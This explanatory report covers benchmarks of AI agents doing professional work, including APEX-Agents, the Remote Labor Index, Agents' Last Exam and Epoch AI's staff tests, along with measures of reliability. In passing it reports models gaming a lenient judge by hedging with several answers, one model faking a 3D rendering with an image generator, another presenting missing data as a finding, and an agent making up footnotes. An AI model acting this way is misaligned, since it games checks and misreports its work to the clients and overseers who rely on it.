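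The results also depend on detailed instructions. In one experiment, the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where in the files to find a figure. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had difficulty working out the context. At the accounting practice, somebody would have to write the detailed request, which for a short reconciliation could take up much of the time the agent saves.

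### APEX-Agents

Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce data and tests for AI developers, built a benchmark in which the agent has to search for what it needs. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on each of 33 invented projects. They played partners, analysts and associates, with one of them as the client, and produced the emails, spreadsheets and slides that such a project generates. Each project became a simulated office with an average of 166 files. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each occupation, and expected each to take a colleague just under two hours.

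In one task, the agent must calculate a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places. It must take the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a particular set of annual accounts, so it has to find both files and choose the right figure in each. Most of the tasks, like this one, require an answer instead of a document. Only 58 of the 480 require the agent to create or edit a file.

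An AI judge marks the result against a checklist of about four requirements, and the agent passes only if the result meets them all. In January 2026 the best agent, running Google's Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of tasks. On average, it met 39.5% of a task's requirements. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge, but its marks matched those of human markers on 98.5% of a sample and showed no clear sign of bias towards its own work.

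Nine months later the top score was above 80%, but by then Mercor had changed the test.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Original, 480 tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% |
| June | Original | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% |
| July | Original | Claude Opus 5 | 43.5% |
| September | 1.1, 240 tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% |
| September | 1.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% |
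| October | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% |

Mercor published the June score in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, the July score in *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*, the September figures in the leaderboard on *APEX Benchmarks*, and the October figure in its *APEX newsletter*.

Opus 5 took first place in July with a lower score than Gemini 3.5 Flash had in June, probably because of a problem Mercor noticed in early July. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models were giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. The judge checked only whether the correct answer appeared somewhere in the output, so hedging raised their scores. A banker who hedged by sending a client two valuations, one using the mean and one the median, would not have finished the job. Mercor calls the practice "scattergunning",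 and it withdrew or withheld the scores of models that did it.

Version 1.1 followed on 8 September. Mercor halved the number of tasks, clarified them, added missing information to the office files and repaired some of the tools. A new AI judge gives hedged answers no credit. Bennett and colleagues say that the clearer tasks raised scores overall. Opus 5 scored 22 points higher on the new version, although the model hadn't changed. The top score rose by 58 points between January and October. If other models gained about as much as Opus 5 from the new version, the change of test accounts for more than a third of that rise.

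The remaining improvement is still large for nine months. But scores are lower in an outside run of the test, Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, where the best is 59.1%, by Alibaba's Qwen4 Max. Gemini 3.5 Flash gets 47.1% there, close to its score on Mercor's original version, so the tasks and the scaffold may account for much of the gap.

Results also vary by occupation. In November, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* listed best scores of 95.3% in consulting, 86.9% in banking and 76.7% in law, each from a different Gemini 4 model. The consulting score doesn't show that an agent would get 95% of a firm's analysts' work right, because every task in version 1.1 has a single correct answer and the files contain the information needed to determine it. This makes the marking fairer, but it excludes cases in which nobody has yet decided which method to use and a good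 analyst would ask.

Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the office's messages in only about 15% of runs, although they were told in their instructions that useful context might be there. Models also don't always pass a task again after passing it once. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model in September, passed 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts.

It is unclear how well Mercor has protected the test from developers who might train on it. Its page says both that the entire dataset is open source and that the full task set stays private to prevent training. When Mercor wrote similar new questions for another test, the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, Sonnet 5.5's score fell from 86.6% on the original to 73.0% on the extended version, and GPT-6 Sol's fell from 89.4% to 63.2%. The new questions may be harder, but the unequal drops suggest that familiarity with the old ones helped some models more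 than others.

### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

Mercor also has an accounting benchmark, APEX-Accounting, with 100 tasks that include reconciliations, financial statements, audit papers and tax treatment. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in September 2026, at 61.8%. When Mercor introduced the benchmark, its *Model releases* summed up the results as "No frontier model can reliably close the books" (finalise the accounts for a period).

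On 1 October Mercor published the headline "AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants". Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that Mercor hired 12 accountants to work through four month-end scenarios without AI. They had to find the right numbers in a company's working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. They averaged about 37%, with individual scores from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. Mercor put the cost of each requirement met at $0.21 for the model and $10.35 for the accountants.

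This is strong evidence that AI can do work of this kind very well. It is weaker evidence about accountants, and four features of the study limit what an employer can take from it:

- Mercor simplified the tasks. On the full APEX-Accounting benchmark, the same model scored 54.5%.
- The study was small. Twelve people and four scenarios make at most 48 human attempts. Twenty successes in a row are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14% on these same four scenarios, and say little about a fifth.
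- The scoring was harsh. The task writers had originally set out to defeat AI models, so they hid realistic traps that built on each other, and one overlooked number could ruin a score. They expected a junior accountant to get about 30% and a mid-level one 55%.
- The accountants worked alone on a company they did not know, with nobody to ask.

Many firms would not call these accountants "junior". All 12 were certified public accountants, the US licence, with about five and a half years' experience on average. People with that background close real companies' books every month, and employers would not keep them if they got 63% of the work wrong. The low average therefore reflects the test conditions at least as much as the accountants' skill. One of the task writers told Barton that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

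Barton makes most of these points himself. He writes that the results don't mean accountants are replaceable, because the tasks tested detail-oriented instruction following, which models do best, and left out client communication and asking the right questions. Mercor considered not publishing the study because it feared people would misread it. These caveats count in the study's favour, but far more people will see the headline than will read them.

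Mercor also has a commercial interest in these results. It sells expert-made data to AI developers and advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in over 30 fields. Developers can see from models' failures on a benchmark what data they still need, and from their successes that such data could be worth buying. This interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but Mercor chose the tasks, hired the accountants, designed the scoring and wrote the headline, so an independent repeat with more people and ordinary month-end work would be valuable.

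The study supports letting an agent do the first pass of the reconciliation in our accountant's month, because the study's tasks also involved digital files and a well-defined output. It offers no evidence about chasing the three missing invoices, since its scenarios included no one the agent could write to.

### Acceptable work and excellent work

GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's, so a model can win with work that no client would accept if the professional's version is also poor. A model can also lose with work that is good enough to use, as experts found for half of GPT-5's losing work. A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead judged work against a fixed standard.

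*MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026) reports preliminary findings from an MIT study, released in April. The researchers gave 41 models more than 11,000 mostly text-based tasks from the US Labor Department's lists. People with experience in the job rated the results from 1 to 9. A 7 meant "minimally sufficient", so a manager could use the work unedited, and a 9 meant "superior". By late 2025, models reached 7 on about 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9 never rose above 50%, however much time they had.

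Bove compares the models to a "disenchanted intern" and concludes that AI is more likely to fail than succeed when a job needs several steps, creativity or precision. That conclusion goes too far, because falling short of the top mark isn't failure and plenty of professional work doesn't need to reach it. An intern whose work needed no edits two times out of three would be quite good. Bove also gives no marks for human workers on the same scale, so readers can't tell how often an ordinary professional would get a 9.

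The standard a firm needs depends on the task. A minimally sufficient email will do for requesting a missing invoice, but advice of that quality on whether to take salary or leave money in the company might cost the client a great deal. Success rates in the study were lower for legal and computing jobs than for the written tasks of construction and maintenance workers.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, includes an example of an answer that is correct but incomplete. A client called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly replied that either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax. It didn't mention that she would lose this exclusion if she sold after about the end of August 2027. Anna hadn't asked about a deadline, but a good adviser would have told her because sales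 can be delayed.

The models in the MIT study are now a year old. The researchers estimated that success rates were rising by up to 11 percentage points a year, and that by 2029 most models would do 80% to 95% of text-based tasks acceptably. They made no forecast for excellent work, and wrote that widespread automation "may still be some distance away", particularly where errors have serious consequences.

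### How much work the tests cover

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of model. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that a benchmark should choose fields by how much advanced AI will earn in them, as in chip design, finance and law, rather than by the size of each sector. They left out government, insurance and real estate and looked for much harder problems. In November 2026 the best model scored 12%, failing nearly nine out of ten tasks. AI matches professionals on most GDPval tasks, so a vendor citing GDPval and a sceptic citing GDPx could both be telling the truth.

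No benchmark comes close to covering the whole economy. By OpenAI's count, the public GDPval tasks include 208 of the 1,470 specific O*NET tasks it considered, or 14%. They involve 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities, or 63%, but these activities are general enough to turn up in almost any office job.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* applies a similar test to 29 benchmarks combined. It counts an O*NET task as covered if at least five test questions match it, and finds that 924 of 18,797 tasks qualify. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage, but calls the figure provisional because its list of benchmarks is incomplete. Those tasks include physical work, which these benchmarks don't test. More surprisingly, there are also gaps in office work. The benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of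 legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI.

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, measured the breadth of each of the 43 benchmarks they studied. GDPval was the broadest, but it covered only 47.8% of work domains (11 of the 23 job families in O*NET) and 58.5% of skills, by which the researchers mean general work activities. Both figures are high estimates of breadth, because one matching test task is enough to count a category as covered.

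Across the 43 benchmarks, tasks concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which the researchers estimate account for less than 5% of US employment. The tests largely omit dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. An accountant's employer can therefore learn a lot from benchmarks about how well an agent finds a wrong figure in a ledger, but very little about how it would handle calling the client who supplied it.

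## How does AI do on whole projects judged by a client's or employer's standard?

In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval. In July the same model completed only 6.3% of a set of real freelance projects well enough that human judges thought a client would accept the work. Both tests compare the model's work with a professional's, but the freelance projects are larger, many need specialist software, and they end in something the client has to use, such as a 3D model, a video or a web application. They are a better guide to what happens when somebody hands over a whole project.

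### The Remote Labor Index

The projects come from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They collected 550 projects, discarded the unsuitable ones, added some from other sources and ended with 240.

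Each project consists of a brief, the files that go with it and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and about $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

An agent gets the brief and files and must produce the finished work without help. A trained judge or subject expert then compares the result with the professional's. The agent's work passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

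Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but dropped them because a deliverable, particularly in design, could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Their judges agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it appears, because almost every deliverable failed in 2025, and two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

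The index leaves out physical work, work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation, and anything that requires dealing with people. It also leaves out back-end programming (the server side of an application), because the judges view everything in a web browser. This probably lowers the score, since agents are good at programming, but leaving out conversations with clients probably raises it.

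### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Date | System | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Anthropic reports the last figure on its product page for the model. The project counts are calculated from the percentages, assuming that every system attempted all 240 projects.

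Early reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gave that figure under the heading "Rising automation". *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. Failing all 22 remaining projects would have lowered Fable 5's rate only to 14.6%, and passing three of them would have given the later figure of 15.8%.

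Both the models and the set-up changed between rounds. In July the Center for AI Safety ran the Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, agents that programmers already use, and added a tool for clicking and typing in ordinary applications. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor if the job needed one. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, the center added a second agent as a critic. It opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision until it found no more problems or the budget ran out.

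The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. The rise from 4.17% to 15.8% therefore reflects a newer model, a stronger scaffold and possibly higher spending. Testing an older model in the new scaffold would have helped to separate these causes, but the July results include no such test. But Opus 4.8 used the same scaffold as Fable 5 and completed about half as many projects.

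These budgets also allow a rough estimate of when a client would save money by letting Fable 5 try first and hiring a freelancer if it fails. If each attempt costs the full $150 and 15.8% succeed, the client saves money on average only on projects that would otherwise cost more than about $950, before counting the time spent judging the results. At a success rate of 41.3%, the threshold falls to about $360, still above the price of the median project. Many attempts cost less than the cap, so the actual thresholds are lower.

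Mazeika and colleagues measure savings with what they call autoflation, the percentage by which the cost of the whole set of projects falls if the client uses the cheapest successful method for each one. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts, so a client would save this much only if they knew in advance which projects the AI would complete.

### The floor plan with the faked picture

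One of the projects began with a scanned plan from a land registry, site photographs and some measurements. The job was to produce a clean floor plan with dimensions, furniture options and photorealistic pictures of the redesigned bathroom. Designers normally make these pictures from a 3D model, so that they show how the room would look if it were built.

GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might not have noticed the problem until they asked to see the rest of the room.

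The newer models drew more accurate floor plans than their predecessors, and Fable 5's was the best. In another project, Fable 5 had to redraw an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Its pictures were far better than earlier models' attempts, but on close inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude. Fable 5 led the July table, but the Center for AI Safety says no client would accept any of the three Fable 5 examples it published, including the ring and the floor plan, as finished work.

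### An AI judge that was too easily pleased

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the center tried to automate it with an agent that opened both versions of a project in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The center calibrated the agent on four older systems, adjusting a single threshold until the agent passed roughly 3% of their work, about the same share as people had. It then used the agent to judge two newer models.

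| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge passed about 2.9 times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did, and about 2.3 times as many of Opus 4.8's. For GPT-5.5, the judge passed about 43 projects and people passed 15. Even if the 43 included all 15 that people passed, people had rejected about two thirds of the projects the judge accepted.

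The judge was much better at ranking the systems. Its order closely matched the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match), and it put both new models well above the old ones. A researcher could use such a judge to find out which of two models is better, but an employer could not rely on it to tell whether the work is good enough.

The center says this is because judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. To catch the faked bathroom, the judge has to open the 3D file, operate the software and look at the geometry, and agents are still weak at that. The AI critic in the new scaffold may also have contributed. It had already sent work back until it found no more faults, so the remaining faults may have been ones that an AI tends to miss.

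The AI judge on APEX-Agents agreed with people far more often, but most of those tasks have a single correct answer. The accounting practice might reasonably use a second AI to check that a reconciliation balances. Before letting AI approve a client presentation, it would have to compare the AI's decisions with a person's, and repeat the comparison whenever it changed models.

### Longer projects were not harder

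Researchers often summarise a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. The method depends on tasks that take people longer also being harder for AI. That is roughly true in programming, but on the RLI the success rate was no lower on projects that had taken professionals longer and, if anything, was slightly higher.

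According to the Center for AI Safety, current models can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, though both can be quick for a skilled person. It also says that models may take minutes to produce digital art or code that would take a person hours. An employer therefore can't assume it is safe to give AI the small jobs and keep the big ones for staff.

The evidence on how project length affects success is fairly thin. GPT-5.5 passed only 15 projects and Opus 4.8 only 20, so grouping them by length leaves a handful in each group. The long projects may also come from different fields than the short ones, so longer jobs could still be harder within a single field.

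### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, was designed as a computer-marked test of long professional projects. The team asked more than 250 experts for work they had already completed, typically over days or weeks. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and most of the tasks are private so that developers can't train on them.

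The agent works on a virtual computer with the relevant software, and a program compares its output with a reference that the agent cannot see. Many tasks also have a requirement that the output must meet to score above zero. In a task about machining a metal part, for instance, the score is zero if the path of the cutting tool collides with anything. Otherwise, the program measures how closely the part matches the reference.

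This rules out work that has no agreed result. Sun and colleagues consider "design a role-playing game with monsters" unsuitable, but would accept rebuilding a particular existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. The exam's tasks are hard to carry out, but somebody has already decided what the right result is. Advising our accountant's client on whether to take a salary or leave the money in the company would not qualify.

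For each system, Sun and colleagues report a pass rate, the share of tasks that earn full credit, and a score, the average mark including partial credit. They divide the public tasks into three tiers. Near-Term tasks are ones that current agents can partly complete, Full-Spectrum has at least one task from each of the 55 fields, and Last-Exam has the hardest. These were the June 2026 results for two of the strongest systems:

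| Tier | GPT-5.5 in Codex: pass rate | Score | Fable 5 in Claude Code: pass rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67 tasks) | 38.1% | 64.7% | 34.3% | 63.4% |
| Full-Spectrum (55) | 22.7% | 36.0% | 20.9% | 34.1% |
| Last-Exam (38) | 0.0% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| All tiers | 24.0% | – | 22.0% | – |

The same combination of GPT-5.5 and Codex scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of work at a computer's command line. On the hardest tier of this benchmark, the best system completed one task out of 38, or 2.6%. That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the tier consists of tasks on which most agents score zero.

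Sun and colleagues found that about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failed runs in Claude Code came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents lacked knowledge of the trade more than the ability to carry out a plan. They often wrote a quick script where a professional would have used the industry's standard software.

### Three results for GPT-6 Astra

By late November the scores were much higher. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the exam, runs a leaderboard called *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* that covers 122 public tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a pass rate of 45.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro tied for second with 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra came fourth with 42.6%. First and fourth place were only four tasks apart (56 passes against 52), so the order of the leaders could easily change on another run.

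In September, OpenAI had given Astra 59.3% on the same exam. Here are the available figures for Astra and its predecessor:

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI, pass rate | 42.6% | 30.3% | 12.3 points |
| Snorkel AI, score with partial credit | 73.1% | 48.4% | 24.7 points |
| OpenAI, measure not named | 59.3% | 53.6% | 5.7 points |

OpenAI labels its row with only the name of the exam. In the next row, for OSWorld 2.0, it gives the version, the subset of tasks and the words "partial score", so it doesn't generally leave such details out.

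The 59.3% figure cannot be the pass rate from a single run of Snorkel's 122 tasks, because passing 72 tasks would give 59.0% and passing 73 would give 59.8%. OpenAI's figures for other models look more like scores that include partial credit than pass rates. It reports 48.7% for Fable 5, which in June passed 22.0% of tasks and scored about 40% on average across the tiers. OpenAI's 53.6% for Sol is also much closer to Sol's score on Snorkel's leaderboard than to Sol's pass rate.

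Partial credit doesn't explain all the differences between OpenAI's figures and the board's, because OpenAI's figure for Astra is 14 points lower. OpenAI also reports the best result at any effort setting, which should raise its figures. Most likely, OpenAI used partial credit on a different set of tasks, perhaps the original version of the exam, but only OpenAI can confirm this.

A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise Astra as scoring 43%, 59% or 73% on Agents' Last Exam. The choice of measure even changes which model leads, with Opus 5.5 ahead of Astra by pass rate and behind it by score. The pass rate is the relevant number for an employer who plans to use the AI's work as delivered. The score with partial credit is of some use to an employer whose staff will finish the job.

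None of these results is strong evidence about any particular profession. Of the 122 tasks, 19 are in business and finance and two are legal, and one of the legal tasks is to calculate fees from a billing register. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also criticize the exam for taking its fields from the O*NET classification. A more basic problem for employers is that two tasks are too few for a law firm to learn much from.

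Snorkel AI also lists a benchmark on building financial models in spreadsheets, which is closer to the accountant's work. Astra passed 15.8% of the 101 tasks when it ran in Codex and 7.9% when it ran in ChatGPT, so staff using ChatGPT, the more familiar product, would have got half as many usable models.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

RLI judges have to imagine a reasonable client. At Epoch AI, the people who set the standard were the ones who would have used the work. The first attempt was small. In February 2026 the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three tasks, and the results are in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026):

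- Claude Code rebuilt the website for a complicated economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article for the newsletter. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in total, it still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again.
- ChatGPT Atlas copied a finished article into the newsletter software and made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

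The October test was more systematic. Mantell and Stewart describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Six models each had about the same background information as a new employee, plus a workspace and a Google account. They got one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch then marked the work against a rubric listing what it would expect from a member of staff.

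Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 65%. If a person had submitted the work, every task would still have needed revision or been sent back. Hong's November test included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again no model met the standard for an employee.

### Why 65% of a rubric is rejected work

A mark of 65% would pass most university exams but would not meet a client's or employer's standard, partly because rubric items differ in difficulty and importance. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

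One mistake can also spoil the parts of a project that are right. Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Under a rubric, its report might still earn marks for a clear chart and good organisation, even though the conclusion was wrong.

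In another task, although Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a graphic with too much information to be readable. Epoch's designer drew a simple chart. Part of the designer's skill was leaving things out, which is hard to put on a checklist. Mazeika and colleagues stopped using their checklists for much the same reason.

An employer also needs every requirement met. If an AI had a 65% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, and each result was independent of the others, it would meet all ten only about 1.3% of the time (0.65¹⁰). In practice, successes tend to occur together, because an agent that has understood a task gets most of it right. The best agent on APEX-Agents in January met 39.5% of requirements. With about four requirements per task, independence would imply a pass rate of roughly 2%, but the agent passed 24.0% of tasks. The share of requirements met,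 or rubric score, therefore cannot be converted into an acceptance rate, although the acceptance rate will usually be a good deal lower.

Rejected work can still be useful if checking and repairing it takes less time than doing the task by hand. A report with the right data but a clumsy structure may save an afternoon. Ho's newsletter article saved no time, because repairing it would have taken longer than writing a new one. The employer usually can't tell whether a draft is worth repairing until someone competent has read it.

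### Are the scores rising too fast for this to matter?

An employer planning for 2028 might argue that these results are already out of date and that the rate of improvement matters more than the level. This argument is strong for the RLI, where the best system passed 6 projects in October 2025, 38 in July 2026 and, by Anthropic's figure, 99 in November. The description on Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page still gives scores in the low single digits. Developers would find it hard to train on the projects, since 230 of the 240 are private.

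The odds of success (passes divided by failures) grew by a factor of about 3.7 between July and November. Another four months at that pace would raise the automation rate to a little over 70% by March 2027. This projection rests on two data points, one of them from a vendor, but it can be checked against the next round of results.

Acceptance rates could jump like this partly because a project has to meet all of its requirements to be accepted. If there are ten independent requirements, raising the chance of meeting each one from 90% to 95% raises the chance of meeting them all from 35% to 60%. An AI can therefore improve steadily for a long time while almost none of its work is accepted, and then its acceptance rate can rise very quickly.

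Part of the measured rise comes from better scaffolds and bigger budgets, but employers can buy those too. On Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice among good scaffolds. The top pass rate on that benchmark rose from 24.0% in June to 45.9% in November, but the set of tasks also changed, which makes the increase harder to interpret. On the newer version, Astra passed 15 more of the 122 tasks than Sol.

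The newest models failed Epoch's tasks in November just as older ones had in February, but this apparent lack of progress is what Ho's forecasts would lead one to expect. Ho had predicted slow progress on the three original tasks, giving each a 5% to 10% chance of success by the end of 2026 and reaching even odds between late 2027 and early 2029. Epoch's average will also tend to understate progress, because Epoch removes a task from the test once AI can do it, as it did with the basic charts.

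Scores are rising fast, especially on the RLI, but jobs won't necessarily disappear at the same rate. The RLI measures a fixed set of past commissions, while OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reports that clients are already changing what they ask freelancers to do. Ho expects a similar change within jobs. If AI gets better than Epoch's staff at preparing questions for a podcast, the harder part will be following up on the answers during the recording. Even with all three tasks automated by 2029, Ho expects to have other work to do.

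## Why can a system with high scores still be unreliable at work?

AI models have become much more accurate over the past two years without becoming much more dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It measured whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Overall reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and barely on general tasks such as finding facts on the web. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5, already have successors, but tests of those successors show a similar gap between accuracy and reliability.

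### What an average hides

Benchmark scores are usually averages. Suppose two agents both score 75%. The first has a three-in-four chance of solving each task, while the second always solves the same three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest. An accounting practice could avoid checking every job only if it used the second agent.

Testers can tell these agents apart by running each task several times. If p is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task, the usual score is the mean of p over all the tasks. The chance of succeeding on all of k independent attempts at one task is p^k, and pass^k is the mean of p^k over all the tasks. The first agent has a p of 0.75 on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. The second always succeeds at 75% of the tasks and always fails at the rest, so its pass^8 is 75%. Any other agent that averages 75% has a pass^8 between these two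 values.

τ-bench, a 2024 customer service benchmark, introduced a measure of how often a model succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the benchmark's retail tasks, but succeeded on all eight attempts at the same task only 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard for the model, the 25% figure would have been about 2%, so much of its success must have come from tasks that it nearly always solved.

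Pass^k is different from pass@k, which developers also report and which measures the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Pass@k is a sensible measure for a programmer who can generate several versions and keep the one that works, but it is of little use for a task like emailing a client, where the first attempt counts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, scores were two to three times lower for success on all three attempts than for success on at least one.

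Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, applied the stricter measure to ordinary office work. They built 507 simulated workflows, such as refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to an application, and ran each one 20 times per model. A simulated customer or employee reveals some facts only if the agent asks for them. Afterwards a program checks the company's records, and the agent fails if any change is wrong, missing or extra.

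| Model | Average success | Workflows with 20 successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Astra and Kimi-K3 would have almost the same score on a leaderboard, but about 80% of Astra's successes came on workflows it never failed, compared with 31% of Kimi-K3's. Astra comes much closer to always solving the same tasks, and a company could find out which tasks those are.

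An average score also hides differences between kinds of work. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 81% of attempts at the retail workflows and 50% at the booking workflows. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69% in retail and 8% in car insurance, so a retail demonstration would have badly misled an insurer about how well it would do insurance work.

The same system can give different results on the same task. One reason is that models normally choose their words partly at random, but when Rabanser and colleagues turned this randomness off where they could, the results still varied. They attribute this to effects such as tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. They also found that many models did worse when the instructions were rephrased without a change of meaning, as when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A system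 that did well in a firm's trial may therefore do worse with clients who word their requests differently.

### Humanity's First Exam

Models are also inconsistent on very simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 136 families of four questions that need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

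The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The strictest measure requires a model to answer each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strictest measure.

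When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed only one of them, so a model that handles three similar invoices correctly may still get the fourth wrong. Different companies' models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while few failed the other three. Using a second company's model to check the first is therefore a less independent check than a practice might suppose.

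Misreading pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. This weakness is a concern for anyone whose clients send photographs of receipts.

The failure rates don't apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. Human volunteers also made mistakes. On the questions they were shown, 90.8% of their individual answers were right, even after the researchers removed questions that fewer than three of four people could solve. The researchers didn't ask volunteers to answer each question four times, so there is no human score on the strict measure.

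### Multiplying the accuracy of each step

If errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step job about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). This calculation is a common argument against agents, but its result depends on both assumptions.

Steps, like the requirements in a rubric, tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an agent understands nine out of ten clients' bookkeeping systems. It gets every step right for those nine and half the steps wrong for the tenth. Its accuracy per step is 95%, and it completes 90% of the jobs, however many steps each job has. Repeated attempts also tend to succeed or fail together. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that raising the single-run success rate to the power k gives pass^k only if the runs are independent. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 97.8% on single questions in Humanity's First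 Exam. Independence would imply about 70% for 16 in a row, but its actual score is 92.4%.

Correcting errors also makes a large difference. If the agent catches and fixes four out of five, its effective accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99%, and it completes 82% of 20-step jobs.

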